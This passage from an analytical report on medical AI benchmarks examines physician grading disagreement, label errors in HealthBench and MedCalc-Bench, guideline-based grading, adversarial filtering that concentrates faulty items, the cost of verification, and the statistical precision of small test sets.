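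- Criteria that called for a value judgement caused slightly more disagreement, but this explained only about 1% of the variation.
- A statistical model using features such as the length of the reply could tell disputed cases from agreed ones only slightly better than a coin toss, and one based on the meaning of the text could not do it at all.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, making the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. Where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

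This second result is surprising, because unsettled medicine seems an obvious reason for doctors to disagree. The likely explanation is that the physicians were judging replies, not choosing treatments. Two specialists who would treat the same lung cancer differently can still agree that a reply explains both options. The Japanese cancer boards, which had to choose treatments, agreed less often when the evidence was weak, so the HealthBench result should not reassure anyone whose test has one reference answer per case.

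Developers can reduce the disagreement that missing information causes. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, physicians may disagree about a reply because the safe dose depends on weight. Adding the weight to the question would remove the problem. However, one group of HealthBench criteria, which had the highest rate of disagreement at 30.0%, tests whether a model asks for missing information, and adding the weight would also remove the reason to ask. For that group, a more specific criterion may work better, such as "asks for the child's weight" instead of "asks for relevant information". Neither change would end most disputes, since the labels for uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

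The data have two serious limits. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two graders, so nearly every dispute is a tie, and the data can't show which physician holds the more common view. No physician graded the same case twice, so a "not met" could be either a slip or a considered opinion that the physician would repeat. More detailed criteria might help with differences of opinion, while slips call for more graders. Borgohain and Mariathas guess, from a study of pathologists, that slips could make up 20–40% of the unexplained variation.

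### How this compares with ordinary practice

Doctors disagree about patients too. Borgohain and Mariathas collect examples from earlier research. Pathologists interpreting breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, the borderline category in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Pathologists who saw the same slides again later repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. In radiology, disagreement is about 30–40%. In trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the manual lists the criteria for the diagnosis.

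These figures can't be compared directly with HealthBench's, because the tasks and the measures of agreement differ. But they make it unlikely that OpenAI hired careless graders. Agreement also depends on the type of case. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scoring answers agreed with each other 77% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 88% on a set from a hospital emergency room.

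Disagreement among clinicians limits what a score can mean. If one physician's verdicts on the HealthBench cases served as the answer key, an equally competent colleague would score about 77.5%. A model that scored 90% might be a better judge than the colleague, or it might just share more of the first physician's habits. In a 2021 analysis that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, Chen and colleagues calculated that if repeated attempts to establish the correct answers agree 70% of the time, a system's measured agreement with those answers could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

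### Which test sets give a figure

OpenAI released the individual HealthBench judgements, so anyone can calculate agreement from them. This is more useful than a published coefficient because readers can choose their own method and see which cases caused disagreement.

MedCTA is less helpful because the appendix that describes how Ashraf and colleagues calculated agreement from their clinicians' independent verdicts does not give the result. They do report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79 from a clinician's scoring of agent runs, which could be mistaken for the agreement result. Alpha measures how closely the three scores given to each run correlate, not whether a second clinician would have given the same scores.

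In PhysicianBench, review continues until full approval, so the final agreement is always complete. Only the verdicts given before the first revision could show how much the reviewers differed. The same applies to the adjudicated rubrics in HealthBench Professional. QuarkMedSearch may not have had two independent readings of each question, which any agreement coefficient requires.

Smaller projects show that measuring agreement between clinicians is practical. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in medical reasoning, reports a kappa of 0.69 between two physicians who independently marked the faulty steps in 1,000 examples. However, both physicians started from the same machine-proposed labels, and anchoring on them could have raised agreement in a way that kappa does not correct for.

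### What to do with a disputed item

Suppose five specialists review the case of the man with operable lung cancer, and three prefer surgery while two prefer chemotherapy with radiotherapy. The developers then have to decide what to put in the answer key.

Clinicians can settle a disagreement by majority vote. If three recommend surgery and two recommend chemotherapy with radiotherapy, surgery becomes the reference answer, and a model that recommends chemotherapy with radiotherapy scores zero, the same as one that recommends no treatment. The finished test also doesn't show whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 5 to 0. Voting works best against random mistakes. If each clinician is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three learned the same bad habit at the same hospital, voting won't correct it. HealthBench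 could rarely have used a vote, since most cases had only two graders.

Unlike a vote, discussion can change clinicians' verdicts. The two specialists who preferred radiotherapy may have missed a scan result and change their minds when they see it, or they may give way because the most senior person in the room wants to operate. The final answer is the same in both cases, so the developers should keep the original verdicts, which takes almost no effort. *MedPRMBench* uses a simpler procedure for its final labels. One physician annotates an example, and a second checks and corrects it. No third physician adjudicates, so the second physician in effect settles every disagreement.

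Dropping a disputed item avoids the argument but makes the test easier. In the table of HealthBench cases, 77% of the judgements are "met" before any cases are dropped. Without the 22.5 disputed cases, 65.75 of the remaining 77.5 are "met", or 85%, so the models' score rises by eight points although their replies are the same. Dropping the disputed cases also reduces the share of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, from 40% to 36% of those with an uncertainty label. These cases are worth keeping because doctors often have to work with incomplete information.

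Another option is to accept both treatments. This is the natural choice for the lung cancer case, as long as the developers also decide how to mark a model that lists both treatments and recommends neither. The accepted answers may still be incomplete, and a model with a third reasonable plan would be marked wrong. Ashraf and colleagues allow several answers in MedCTA only if they have the same clinical meaning, a rule that accepts different wordings of a finding but would not cover two different treatments.

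Finally, the developers could keep all five opinions. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because it separates a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. It is expensive because two opinions per item give very little information about how doctors in general are divided, so the developers would have to pay for more. They would also have to decide how to turn the opinions into a score. Giving the radiotherapy answer 40% of the points, because two of the five chose it, would treat popularity as correctness. In the adrenal case, a lone doctor who noticed the steroid eye drops would be right. It seems safer to report two scores, one for the items on which doctors agreed and one for the rest.

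### Written evidence instead of opinion

All of these methods start from reviewers' opinions. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue against this starting point, warning that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion could build regional biases and individual doctors' quirks into the test. They are particularly concerned about Africa, where the test's sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases matters more and local guidelines may differ from the advice the rubrics reward. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria supported by better evidence.

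Their argument does not depend on how often physicians disagree. If every reviewer has the same bias, kappa is 1 and the answer is still wrong. An outsider can at least check a written source. *ClinConsensus* makes a related complaint, that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China.

Guidelines also allow much larger tests than a panel of doctors could easily write by hand. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) draws on 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents.

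*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) takes its correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which gather the studies on a medical question and rate the certainty of the combined evidence from very low to high on the GRADE scale. The test has 65 questions from 50 reviews published between July and October 2026, so recent that most models are unlikely to have learned their conclusions in training. The agent searches two databases of medical papers, then reports whether the treatment works, how large the effect is, how certain the evidence is and what harms are known.

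A language model grades most of the answer against a rubric with fixed points. The agent gets 3 points for the correct direction of the effect, 2 for its size and margin of error, and 2 for a certainty rating within one level of the review's. It loses 6 points for citing a source it never retrieved.

Four openly available models had average scores of 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1 when they were free to find the review itself. Answers failed in 2.3% of cases where the agent had read the review and in 29.8% of cases where it had never retrieved it. One agent read a 2020 Cochrane review but did not look for the newer reviews that, according to its database record, now covered the question. It reported low certainty, whereas the current review has high certainty that the treatment makes no difference. The most common fault, found in 19–33% of runs depending on the model, was wording that did not match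 the certainty of the evidence and was usually too strong.

Gumus also ran 40 of the questions with the review hidden and the search limited to papers that had existed when the reviewers did their own search. Average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. The agents were partly at fault, because many kept searching until they ran out of steps and never answered. But of 17 failed answers that an AI coder examined, 10 had stated less certainty than the review. Those agents had faithfully reported what they could find, and they lost points for not reproducing a judgement that the Cochrane reviewers had made with more material.

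Graders still disagreed despite using a written source. A second language model graded 169 of the answers and penalized 43% of them for citing an irrelevant source, compared with 1% for the original grader. The difference was large enough to change which agents could be ranked above others. Although Cochrane reviewers had settled what the evidence showed, nobody had decided whether a source counts as irrelevant if the agent openly describes it as indirect.

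Gumus, an engineer, drafted the rubrics with the help of an AI model, and physicians were still reviewing them in late November 2026. Each physician marks every criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". If several physicians take part, they do this independently and settle their differences in writing before the rubrics become final.

One difficulty with relying on guidelines is that they differ between countries, so a test based on one set would mark down advice that is standard elsewhere. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, built a test at Google from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians with separate US and international editions. They found enough differences between the editions, across 82 topics, to write 731 patient scenarios, each with both US and international grading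 criteria. Without access to the guidance, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher by the US criteria than by the international ones.

Guidance also changes quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the publisher revised 283 of the US topics that Bergamaschi and colleagues used, and 140 of the revisions changed the substance of the advice. In Gumus's test, 29 questions come from Cochrane reviews with an earlier version that can be compared with the new one, and the main conclusion changed for 11 of them.

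Developers can manage both problems by stating the country in the question, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did, and attaching a dated version of the guideline to each answer, as Mutisya and colleagues propose. When the guideline changes, they can find and correct the affected items. A panel's opinion goes out of date just as easily, but developers may not notice because no new edition is published.

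Questions that written evidence does not answer are harder to deal with. Gumus's test includes only topics that someone thought worth a full review, yet the evidence is of low or very low certainty, or missing, for 30 of its 65 questions. *BMJ Best Practice* fills such gaps with expert opinion. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of how language models could help update guidelines, concludes that expert panels are still needed to weigh factors such as cost and resource use. A test based on guidelines therefore still contains opinion, though that opinion comes from a panel that usually had more time and evidence than a test's reviewers.

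Guidelines and reviews also describe groups of patients, so doctors can have good reasons to depart from them when a patient has several diseases or does not want the standard treatment. Gumus's rubric deducts 3 points if an agent recommends a treatment for a particular patient, because the reviews cannot support such a recommendation. PhysicianBench, however, requires this kind of recommendation. The adrenal patient's doctor could learn from a guideline how to replace cortisol, but not which form of the disease the patient has.

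## Errors that survive review

A *label error* is a wrong reference answer or grading rule. Two competent doctors can disagree about a sound item, but both would want to correct a label error once they saw it. Many known examples come from HealthBench and from MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 test set in which a model reads a patient's case history and calculates a medical score.

The simplest kind of error is a wrong fact. One MedCalc-Bench program adds up points for a patient's long-term illnesses. Krohn-Grimberghe found in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) that the code misspelled "disease" in "liver_diease", so patients with liver disease received no points for it.

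Other reference answers are correct, but not the only correct ones. Many MedCalc-Bench histories follow a patient for weeks, and the question doesn't specify which day to score. A man with pneumonia can have a high severity score on arrival and a low one when he goes home, but the answer key lists only one score.

Some items leave out information needed to answer them. A physician who reviewed sample questions for *Medmarks* found one from MedQA that referred to "the summary above" but included no summary.

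In tests with rubrics, the grading rule itself can be wrong. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan and found several faulty rules. In one conversation, the user is with a patient who has severe chest pain and falling blood pressure, and a reply loses 8 points for correctly telling the user to stay on the line and follow the dispatcher's instructions. Another criterion, worth minus 7 points, reads in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." In a third conversation, a breastfeeding woman with postnatal depression asks when to take her antidepressant. A reply that suggests splitting or skipping doses can gain 7 points under one criterion and lose 10 under another, because the rubric combines several physicians' criteria and nobody reconciled them.

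Finally, an answer can be right when a clinician approves it and wrong two years later, because the guideline behind it has changed.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench provides answers for 11,100 case histories taken from medical papers, 1,047 of them for testing and the rest for training. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, matched each patient with one of 55 medical calculators. The stronger GPT-4 then picked out the values the calculator needed, and programs written by the research team did the arithmetic. The team reviewed the test items by hand.

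One item that passed this review concerns a 58-year-old man with diabetes whose blood is dangerously acidic. The task is to calculate his anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. His uncorrected gap is 30, which is very high. The correction adds 2.5 for every unit of albumin below 4. His history contains no albumin result, so GPT-4 used his haemoglobin, 17.1. No living patient has an albumin level that high. This made the correction minus 32.75 and the reference answer minus 2.75. A model would have been marked wrong for responding that the albumin result was missing.

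In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) re-checked a clinical test set in three stages so that doctors saw only the items most likely to need their review.

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, read each history together with the reference answer and the values behind it. The researchers ran it five times per item and counted a likely error if at least four runs objected. This gave 279 items, or 26.6% of the test. A physician looked at seven of them from his own field and agreed with the objection every time.
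2. The same model started again with only the history and the question. It could search, run code, or reply that nobody could calculate the score. Ye and colleagues generally accepted a new label if four of five runs agreed, which happened for 887 items. The new label differed from the old by more than 5% for 220 of these, and for another 66 it was "unknown". Together they make up 27.3% of the test.
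3. Three physicians recalculated 50 items on which the old and new labels disagreed most. One physician handled each item and saw neither label. The new labels matched the physician's answer 37 times (74%) and the original labels 10 times (20%).

Ye and colleagues picked the 50 items because something seemed wrong with them, so the 20% does not describe the original labels in general. The new labels were not always right either, since in at least three cases the physician agreed with neither the original label nor the new one.

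Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or impossible to calculate. "At least" is a little strong. The physicians rejected 40 of the 50 original labels they saw, and at that rate across all 286 suspect items, about 22% of the test would be wrong. The rate could be lower among the items they didn't see, where the two labels were closer. But this estimate leaves out the 160 items on which the model's runs gave conflicting answers, and these probably include many bad ones. The close match between the first two stages adds less support than it seems to, because both used the same model. Ye and colleagues also cite a separate review with clinicians, in which another team recommended removing 10.3% of the items, which is still more than the gap between many competing models.

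For the 66 items with no computable answer, Ye and colleagues suggest keeping the question and changing the reference answer to "unknown". The case of the man with the missing albumin result would then be a useful test of whether a model answers "unknown" when it cannot do the calculation.

### What wrong labels do to scores

Ye and colleagues also tested four leading models of February 2026 on the 887 relabelled items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because most of the corrected labels came from a language model with search and code tools. The tested models had similar tools and may share some of that model's tendencies.

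If the new labels are right, 286 of the 887 original answers were wrong, and a model that made no mistakes would have scored about 68% against the original labels. All four models were already close to that score, so they had little room to score higher, even though they appeared to fail a third of the calculations. The original scores are therefore very little help in judging which model was best.

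*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) has a formula for the effect of imperfect human checking, which works equally well for an imperfect answer key:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Here θ is the model's true accuracy, r is the score it receives, s is the share of its right answers that the key marks as right, and α is the share of its wrong answers that the key marks as right. Suppose s is 90% and α is 2%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% then scores 85.6%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 76.8%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models has shrunk from 10 points to 8.8. The order is still correct, which is often a reason not to worry about label errors.

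The ranking of models is reliable only if the errors affect every model alike. An answer key built from GPT-4's readings rewards models that misread a history in the same way as GPT-4. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with two Japanese versions of the 79 conversations, one translated by machine and one that physicians had corrected and adapted. The two rankings were similar overall, with only about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changing places. One of those pairs was Weblab-MedLLM, a model trained further on Japanese medical texts, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The medical model led by 0.517 to 0.497 on the translated version but trailed by 0.510 to 0.574 on the corrected one, so the translated version would have misled anyone choosing between the two.

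Individual verdicts changed far more than the ranking. Regrading the same replies changed 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% on unchanged criteria, where the only cause was the grader's inconsistency. In one conversation about chest pain, the translated rubric required Brazilian ambulance numbers. None of the 54 replies met that criterion, while 48 met the Japanese version. Of the 772 reworded criteria in the whole set, 335 were adapted to Japan, 231 changed only in wording, and 58 were clearly general improvements, such as fixes to faulty rules. The changed verdicts therefore don't measure HealthBench's error rate, but they show that a stable ranking is poor evidence that the individual items are right.

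### Training on wrong labels

Wrong labels can do further damage if developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earn a reward. Here the reward depends on matching the label, so when a label is wrong, the model earns the reward for a wrong calculation.

Ye and colleagues tested this with two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained both on the same 4,593 items with the same settings, but rewarded one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Before training, both copies agreed with the physicians on 28% of the 50 items the physicians had recalculated. By the last part of training, the copy trained on the original labels agreed with them on 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recalculated labels on 51.9%.

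The choice of label should matter most on those 50 items. On all 887 items the difference was 8.7 points, but this was measured against the recalculated labels, which favours the copy trained on labels from the same source. On MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the difference was about one point. The wrong labels seem to have taught the model to make mistakes on this particular task without much harming its wider medical knowledge. Ye and colleagues tested only one small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

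The experiment also makes high scores on the original test harder to interpret. The best published result in Krohn-Grimberghe's survey was 74%, from a system trained and tested on the original data. That is about what a perfect model would score if 27% of the labels were wrong. The system may have calculated almost perfectly or learned some of the errors in the labels.

### Errors in other test sets

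MedCalc-Bench is probably an unusually bad case, because an old model extracted the values and faulty programs added them up. Audits of physician-written tests have found fewer errors, though the audits looked for different things.

When physicians reviewed the adapted HealthBench rubrics, they raised concerns about 67 items. Hisada and colleagues traced roughly a third of these to the original HealthBench, or about 2% of the 1,020 criteria under review. This figure is a minimum, because other physicians had corrected some faults at an earlier stage. The language model that drafted the adaptation detected some contradictions and unfinished sentences, but only the physicians noticed criteria that counted the same behaviour twice.

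*Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compares the criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria with clinical content, 881 were supported by a guideline, 67 had no support in the guideline consulted, and 28 contradicted it. For the other nine, the guideline described the evidence as lacking or disputed. The 3% contradiction rate is reassuring, and it may be an overestimate. A language model made the comparisons, and the researchers put its error rate at up to 3%, which could account for all 28 contradictions. But a comparison with guidelines cannot detect a criterion with the wrong number of points, or two criteria that conflict with each other.

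Exam questions have errors too. For *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), medical students reviewed questions from MedQA and other older test sets and removed those with wrong answers or no medical content. Such questions had been in use for years, and many developers had reported scores on them.

### Why hard items contain more errors

Developers want difficult questions because a test that every model passes cannot show which models are better. They usually find these questions by running a model on a large pool and keeping the ones it fails, but this also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong.

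Suppose a pool of 1,000 items includes 50 with wrong answers in the key. A model that solves 90% of the 950 sound items fails 95 of them. It also fails the 50 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. If the developer keeps the 145 items the model failed as "hard" items, about a third of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the original pool.

The problem gets worse as models improve:

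| Share of sound items the model solves | Sound items it fails | Faulty items it fails | Faulty share of the "hard" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

A filter that did little harm with the models of 2023 could leave a test full of faulty items if a developer used it with a model from late 2026. Keeping only the items that several models all fail has a similar effect, because it removes more of the sound items but few of the faulty ones.

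The calculation assumes that a model never matches a wrong key, which is too pessimistic for items with two valid answers, because the model may choose the one in the key. If the model in the example matched half of the faulty keys, the faulty share would fall from 34% to 21%.

Krohn-Grimberghe tested models on a later version of MedCalc-Bench, with 1,100 items and corrected labels, and gave them the formulas. A mid-range model failed 198 items in its best run, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 140 of those. Of the remaining 58, he attributed 19 to faults in the labels or the grading and 29 to the model, and he could not settle the other 10. Those 19 items are less than 2% of the test but about a third of the items left unsolved. He estimates that a model could score at most 95–97% on this version. He worked alone and relied partly on the model's explanations of its failures, so the exact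 split is uncertain.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled 319 medical exam questions, choosing 80% of them because a language model had got them wrong. On 97 of the 319 questions (30%), neither of two clinicians gave the answer in the key. Clinicians also get hard questions wrong, so the key must be right on some of those 97, but such a set needs another check before anyone uses it.

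Faulty items are much less common when the original questions were sound. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* covers official Spanish exams for entry to specialist training in the health professions. A language model reviewed 253 wrong answers and attributed only 12 of them (5%) to a faulty question or answer key, but no clinician confirmed its classifications.

Some of QuarkMedSearch's questions come from the deliberately difficult Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-check of the whole exam, the items that failed the first round had more faults in their answers and explanations than in their questions. A reviewer who checks only that a question is clear would miss most of these faults.

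The questions that Lin and colleagues generated themselves have some protection against wrong answer keys. The memory check tends to keep questions with wrong keys, but the later check for agreement among searching agents removes many of them. The borrowed questions depended on the experts' review to catch these errors.

HealthBench Professional used a milder filter, which made hard examples about 3.5 times as common. If all the faulty rubrics were among those examples, they would become more common by the same factor, and a rate of 5% would rise to 17.5%. The low rate of contradictions with guidelines suggests that the real rate is well below 17.5%, at least for errors of medical fact.

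### What extra review would offset this

The extra review has to come after the hard items are selected. In the example, reducing the faulty share of the hard set to the original 5% means finding 45 of the 50 faulty items. A reviewer who catches 70% of them leaves 15, which is 14% of the remaining set. If a second reviewer independently catches 70% of what the first one missed, only four or five are left, just under 5%. Two such reviews would therefore be enough, and they need to cover only 145 items instead of 1,000.

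The second review works this well only if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes. They should work out the answer before seeing the key, as most of Ye and colleagues' physicians did. There is some evidence that a second opinion helps. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions written by language models. A single physician matched the expected answer on 22 of 30 questions (73%), while pairs whose disagreements went to adjudication matched it on 55 of 60 (92%). The two groups answered different questions and the samples are small, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

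Developers who cannot run two reviews can start with the items that almost every model fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, went back to the original exam papers for every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the keys, both for a high-school exam with 25 such questions.

This method misses errors that the models share with the answer key. If a tested model also mistakes haemoglobin for albumin, its answer matches the wrong key and the item looks easy. So reviewers should also check a random sample of the items models pass.

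### How reference answers age

A correct answer can become wrong when clinical guidance changes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to advise converting high daily doses of methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine by multiplying by 12. It now advises multiplying by 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. For a patient on 70 mg of methadone a day, the result falls from 840 mg to 329 mg. Ye and colleagues found that some US states still published the old rule in 2025, so an agent could find an official source for either answer.

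A test of search ability with outdated answers can penalise agents for searching well. A model that learned the old rule in training and answers from memory is marked correct, while an agent that finds the current guidance is marked wrong.

Deep-search questions are especially vulnerable to changes on the web because their answers depend on a chain of pages. To answer QuarkMedSearch's question about a hospital's "honorary project" in 2025, an agent has to identify the hospital through the corresponding author of a research paper. If the author moves and the profile page changes, the chain may lead to a different hospital. If the page disappears, the question may become unanswerable. The hospital could also announce another honour from 2025, which would give the question a second valid answer. Specifying the year only rules out honours from later years.

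Questions can also become easier over time. Lin and colleagues' experts confirmed that leading models could not answer the questions from memory, but later models, trained on newer web pages, may be able to. An agent could then score well with little searching, even though every reference answer is still correct.

Developers can keep reference answers current for longer by dating each question, saving copies of the pages that support the answer, and repeating the search at intervals. *InclusionMed* considers whether reference answers still hold under current guidelines and policies before accepting a test set. Hisada and colleagues published the physicians' reasons for each change to their Japanese rubrics, which reflect a 2025 guideline on blood pressure and 2026 rules on HPV vaccination. When the guidance changes again, someone can use those reasons to find the affected criteria.

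Correcting a test set creates another problem, because scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. The MedCalc-Bench team began releasing revised versions in November 2025. One came with only brief notes on what had changed, although Ye and colleagues estimate that it replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations. When they tried to reproduce the MedCalc-Bench scores that Anthropic had published for its healthcare launch in January 2026, they came much closer using the original version than the revised one, which suggests that Anthropic had not switched. A MedCalc-Bench score therefore means little unless the developer states which version produced it.

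## What verification costs and how many items are enough

Careful checking takes a lot of clinicians' time, and few developers publish how much they used. Four teams give enough detail to work out the time per item.

### Hours per item

Ashraf and colleagues report 321 hours of human work on MedCTA's 107 tasks, or three hours a task. Selecting images and drafting questions took 72 hours, and clinical checking and final formatting took 85, or about 48 minutes a task. The other 164 hours, about half the total, went to turning machine-drafted tool trajectories into ones that ran reliably, even though each task needs only two to four tool calls.

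Each PhysicianBench task went through at least two rounds of review, the first of which took 20 minutes. If later rounds took as long, review took at least 40 minutes a task, or about 67 hours for the set. The specialists' original replies came from ordinary care, so Liu and colleagues did not have to pay for them. A team without an archive of such replies would need more time.

Hisada and colleagues budgeted an hour of physician time for each HealthBench conversation they adapted for Japan. A specialist had 30 minutes to revise the machine draft, and two independent reviewers had 15 minutes each, which included grading a model's reply.

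The most detailed time records come from Canvas Medical, a US company whose program turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's record. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing rubrics for the program. A rubric was accepted only if it consistently scored the note its author liked best above the one they liked least, and only about half were accepted. The company reports 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, but many accepted rubrics went unused. The finished test uses 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, and the total time comes to 67 minutes per case.

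| Test set | Clinicians' work on each item | Clinician time per item |
|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench | Two or more review sessions | At least 40 minutes |
| MedCTA | Checking the question, trajectory and answer | About 48 minutes |
| JHealthBench-L | One revision and two reviews | 60 minutes (budgeted) |
| Shah and colleagues' rubrics | Two rubrics, plus work on unused ones | About 67 minutes |

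Lin and colleagues do not report how long verification took for QuarkMedSearch. Agents needed an average of 27 tool calls per question on a sample from the same software, so an expert who repeats the search properly could easily take more than an hour.

### What an hour costs

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage advice with physicians', reports paying physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. At the US rate, the PhysicianBench reviews would cost at least $13,000 and MedCTA's clinical stage about $17,000. Both sums are estimates, since neither team says what it paid. Hisada and colleagues paid their physicians about 860,000 yen in total, or roughly 11,000 yen per case.

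Some teams pay by the item. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, paid physicians in Bangladesh 20 taka for each reference answer, which took two or three minutes to write, and 5 taka for each rating. This came to 400–600 taka an hour for answers and about 300 for ratings, compared with about 346 for a government doctor on entry-level pay. *ProMedical* (2026) paid physicians with at least five years' experience $4 per example, which it describes as generous for text annotation.

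At $200 an hour, $4 pays for 72 seconds of a doctor's time. That is enough to judge which of two short replies is better, but not to open the adrenal patient's record and notice the steroid eye drops. A low cost per item may therefore mean that the reviewers had little time, so the hours are worth publishing along with the fee. *LLMEval-Med* (2025), like many papers, says only that its annotators received "appropriate compensation".

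### The precision of a small test

At about an hour per item, many teams stop at around a hundred items. A model's score then depends partly on which items happened to be in the test. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this effect:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a test score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of items the model gets right and n is the number of items. QuarkMedSearch's agent answered 55.7% of 140 questions correctly, so its standard error is √(0.557 × 0.443 / 140) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. An interval of two standard errors on each side of the score covers the true score, which is what the agent would get on an endless supply of similar questions, about 95% of the time. For this agent, the interval runs from about 47% to 64%.

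GLM-5, a much larger general model, answered 82 questions correctly on the same test (58.57%), compared with 78 (55.71%) for Lin and colleagues' agent. If each score has a standard error of 4.2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(4.2² + 4.2²), or 5.9 points. The observed gap of 2.9 points is about half of that, so the test can't rank the two. It can detect larger differences, such as the agent's lead of 21 questions over the model it was built from, which is about two and a half standard errors and unlikely to be luck.

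Scores on a scale have the same problem. When a clinician graded 36 MedCTA runs from each of four models, the best model averaged 37.9 out of 100, with a 95% interval from 29.2 to 46.5. The next best averaged 28.5, and its interval went up to 35.4, so the two intervals overlap.

### Why repeating the test is not enough

An agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so developers often run the whole test several times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this inconsistency from the noise due to the choice of questions. With k runs on the same n items, the square of the standard error is

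SE² = (Q + R/k) / n

where Q is the variation between items in how often the model succeeds, and R is the variation between runs on the same item. More runs reduce only R/k. Even with an unlimited number of runs, Q/n remains.

PhysicianBench shows how much of a score's uncertainty can come from the choice of tasks and how much from variation between runs. Liu and colleagues ran each agent three times on the 100 tasks, and the best agent completed 46.3% on average. That agent's published success and consistency rates imply that it completed 28 tasks every time, 21 twice, 13 once and 38 never. From those counts, the standard error is about 5.0 percentage points for one run and 4.2 for the average of three. More runs on the same tasks could not reduce it below about 3.7. The paper reports the score as 46.3 ± 1.2, but the 1.2 appears to be the spread between the three runs. A different set of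 100 tasks could change the score much more than that.

Lin and colleagues also say they averaged three runs. Such an average should correspond to a whole number of correct answers only about a third of the time, but eight of the nine scores in their main comparison do, so some may come from a single run. Either way, all the models answered the same 140 questions, and averaging can't show how they would do on others.

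### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, a hard question tends to lower both scores, and this part of the noise cancels out. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of that by looking only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the first model alone solved b questions and the second alone solved c, the standard error of the difference is approximately

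√(b + c) / n

Suppose GLM-5 and the agent from Lin and colleagues disagreed on 40 questions, with GLM-5 right on 22 and the agent right on 18. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then 4.5 points instead of 5.9. If they disagreed on only ten questions, with GLM-5 right on seven and the agent right on three, the standard error falls to 2.3 points. The published totals fit either case.

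However, no split could settle the ranking. In the best case for GLM-5, it correctly answered every question the agent did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either one. All four would then favour the same model one time in eight, and few researchers would rank the models on that basis.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting differences between models with their paired standard errors, and calculating the required sample size before the test. The table assumes models that score around 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

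| True difference between the models | Items if each model has its own questions | Items if both answer the same questions and disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 each | 155 |
| 5 points | 1,570 each | 625 |
| 3 points | 4,360 each | 1,740 |

So a set of 140 questions is nearly large enough to detect a 10-point difference if the developers compare the models question by question. This pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, question noise in paired comparisons was typically less than half as large as run noise.

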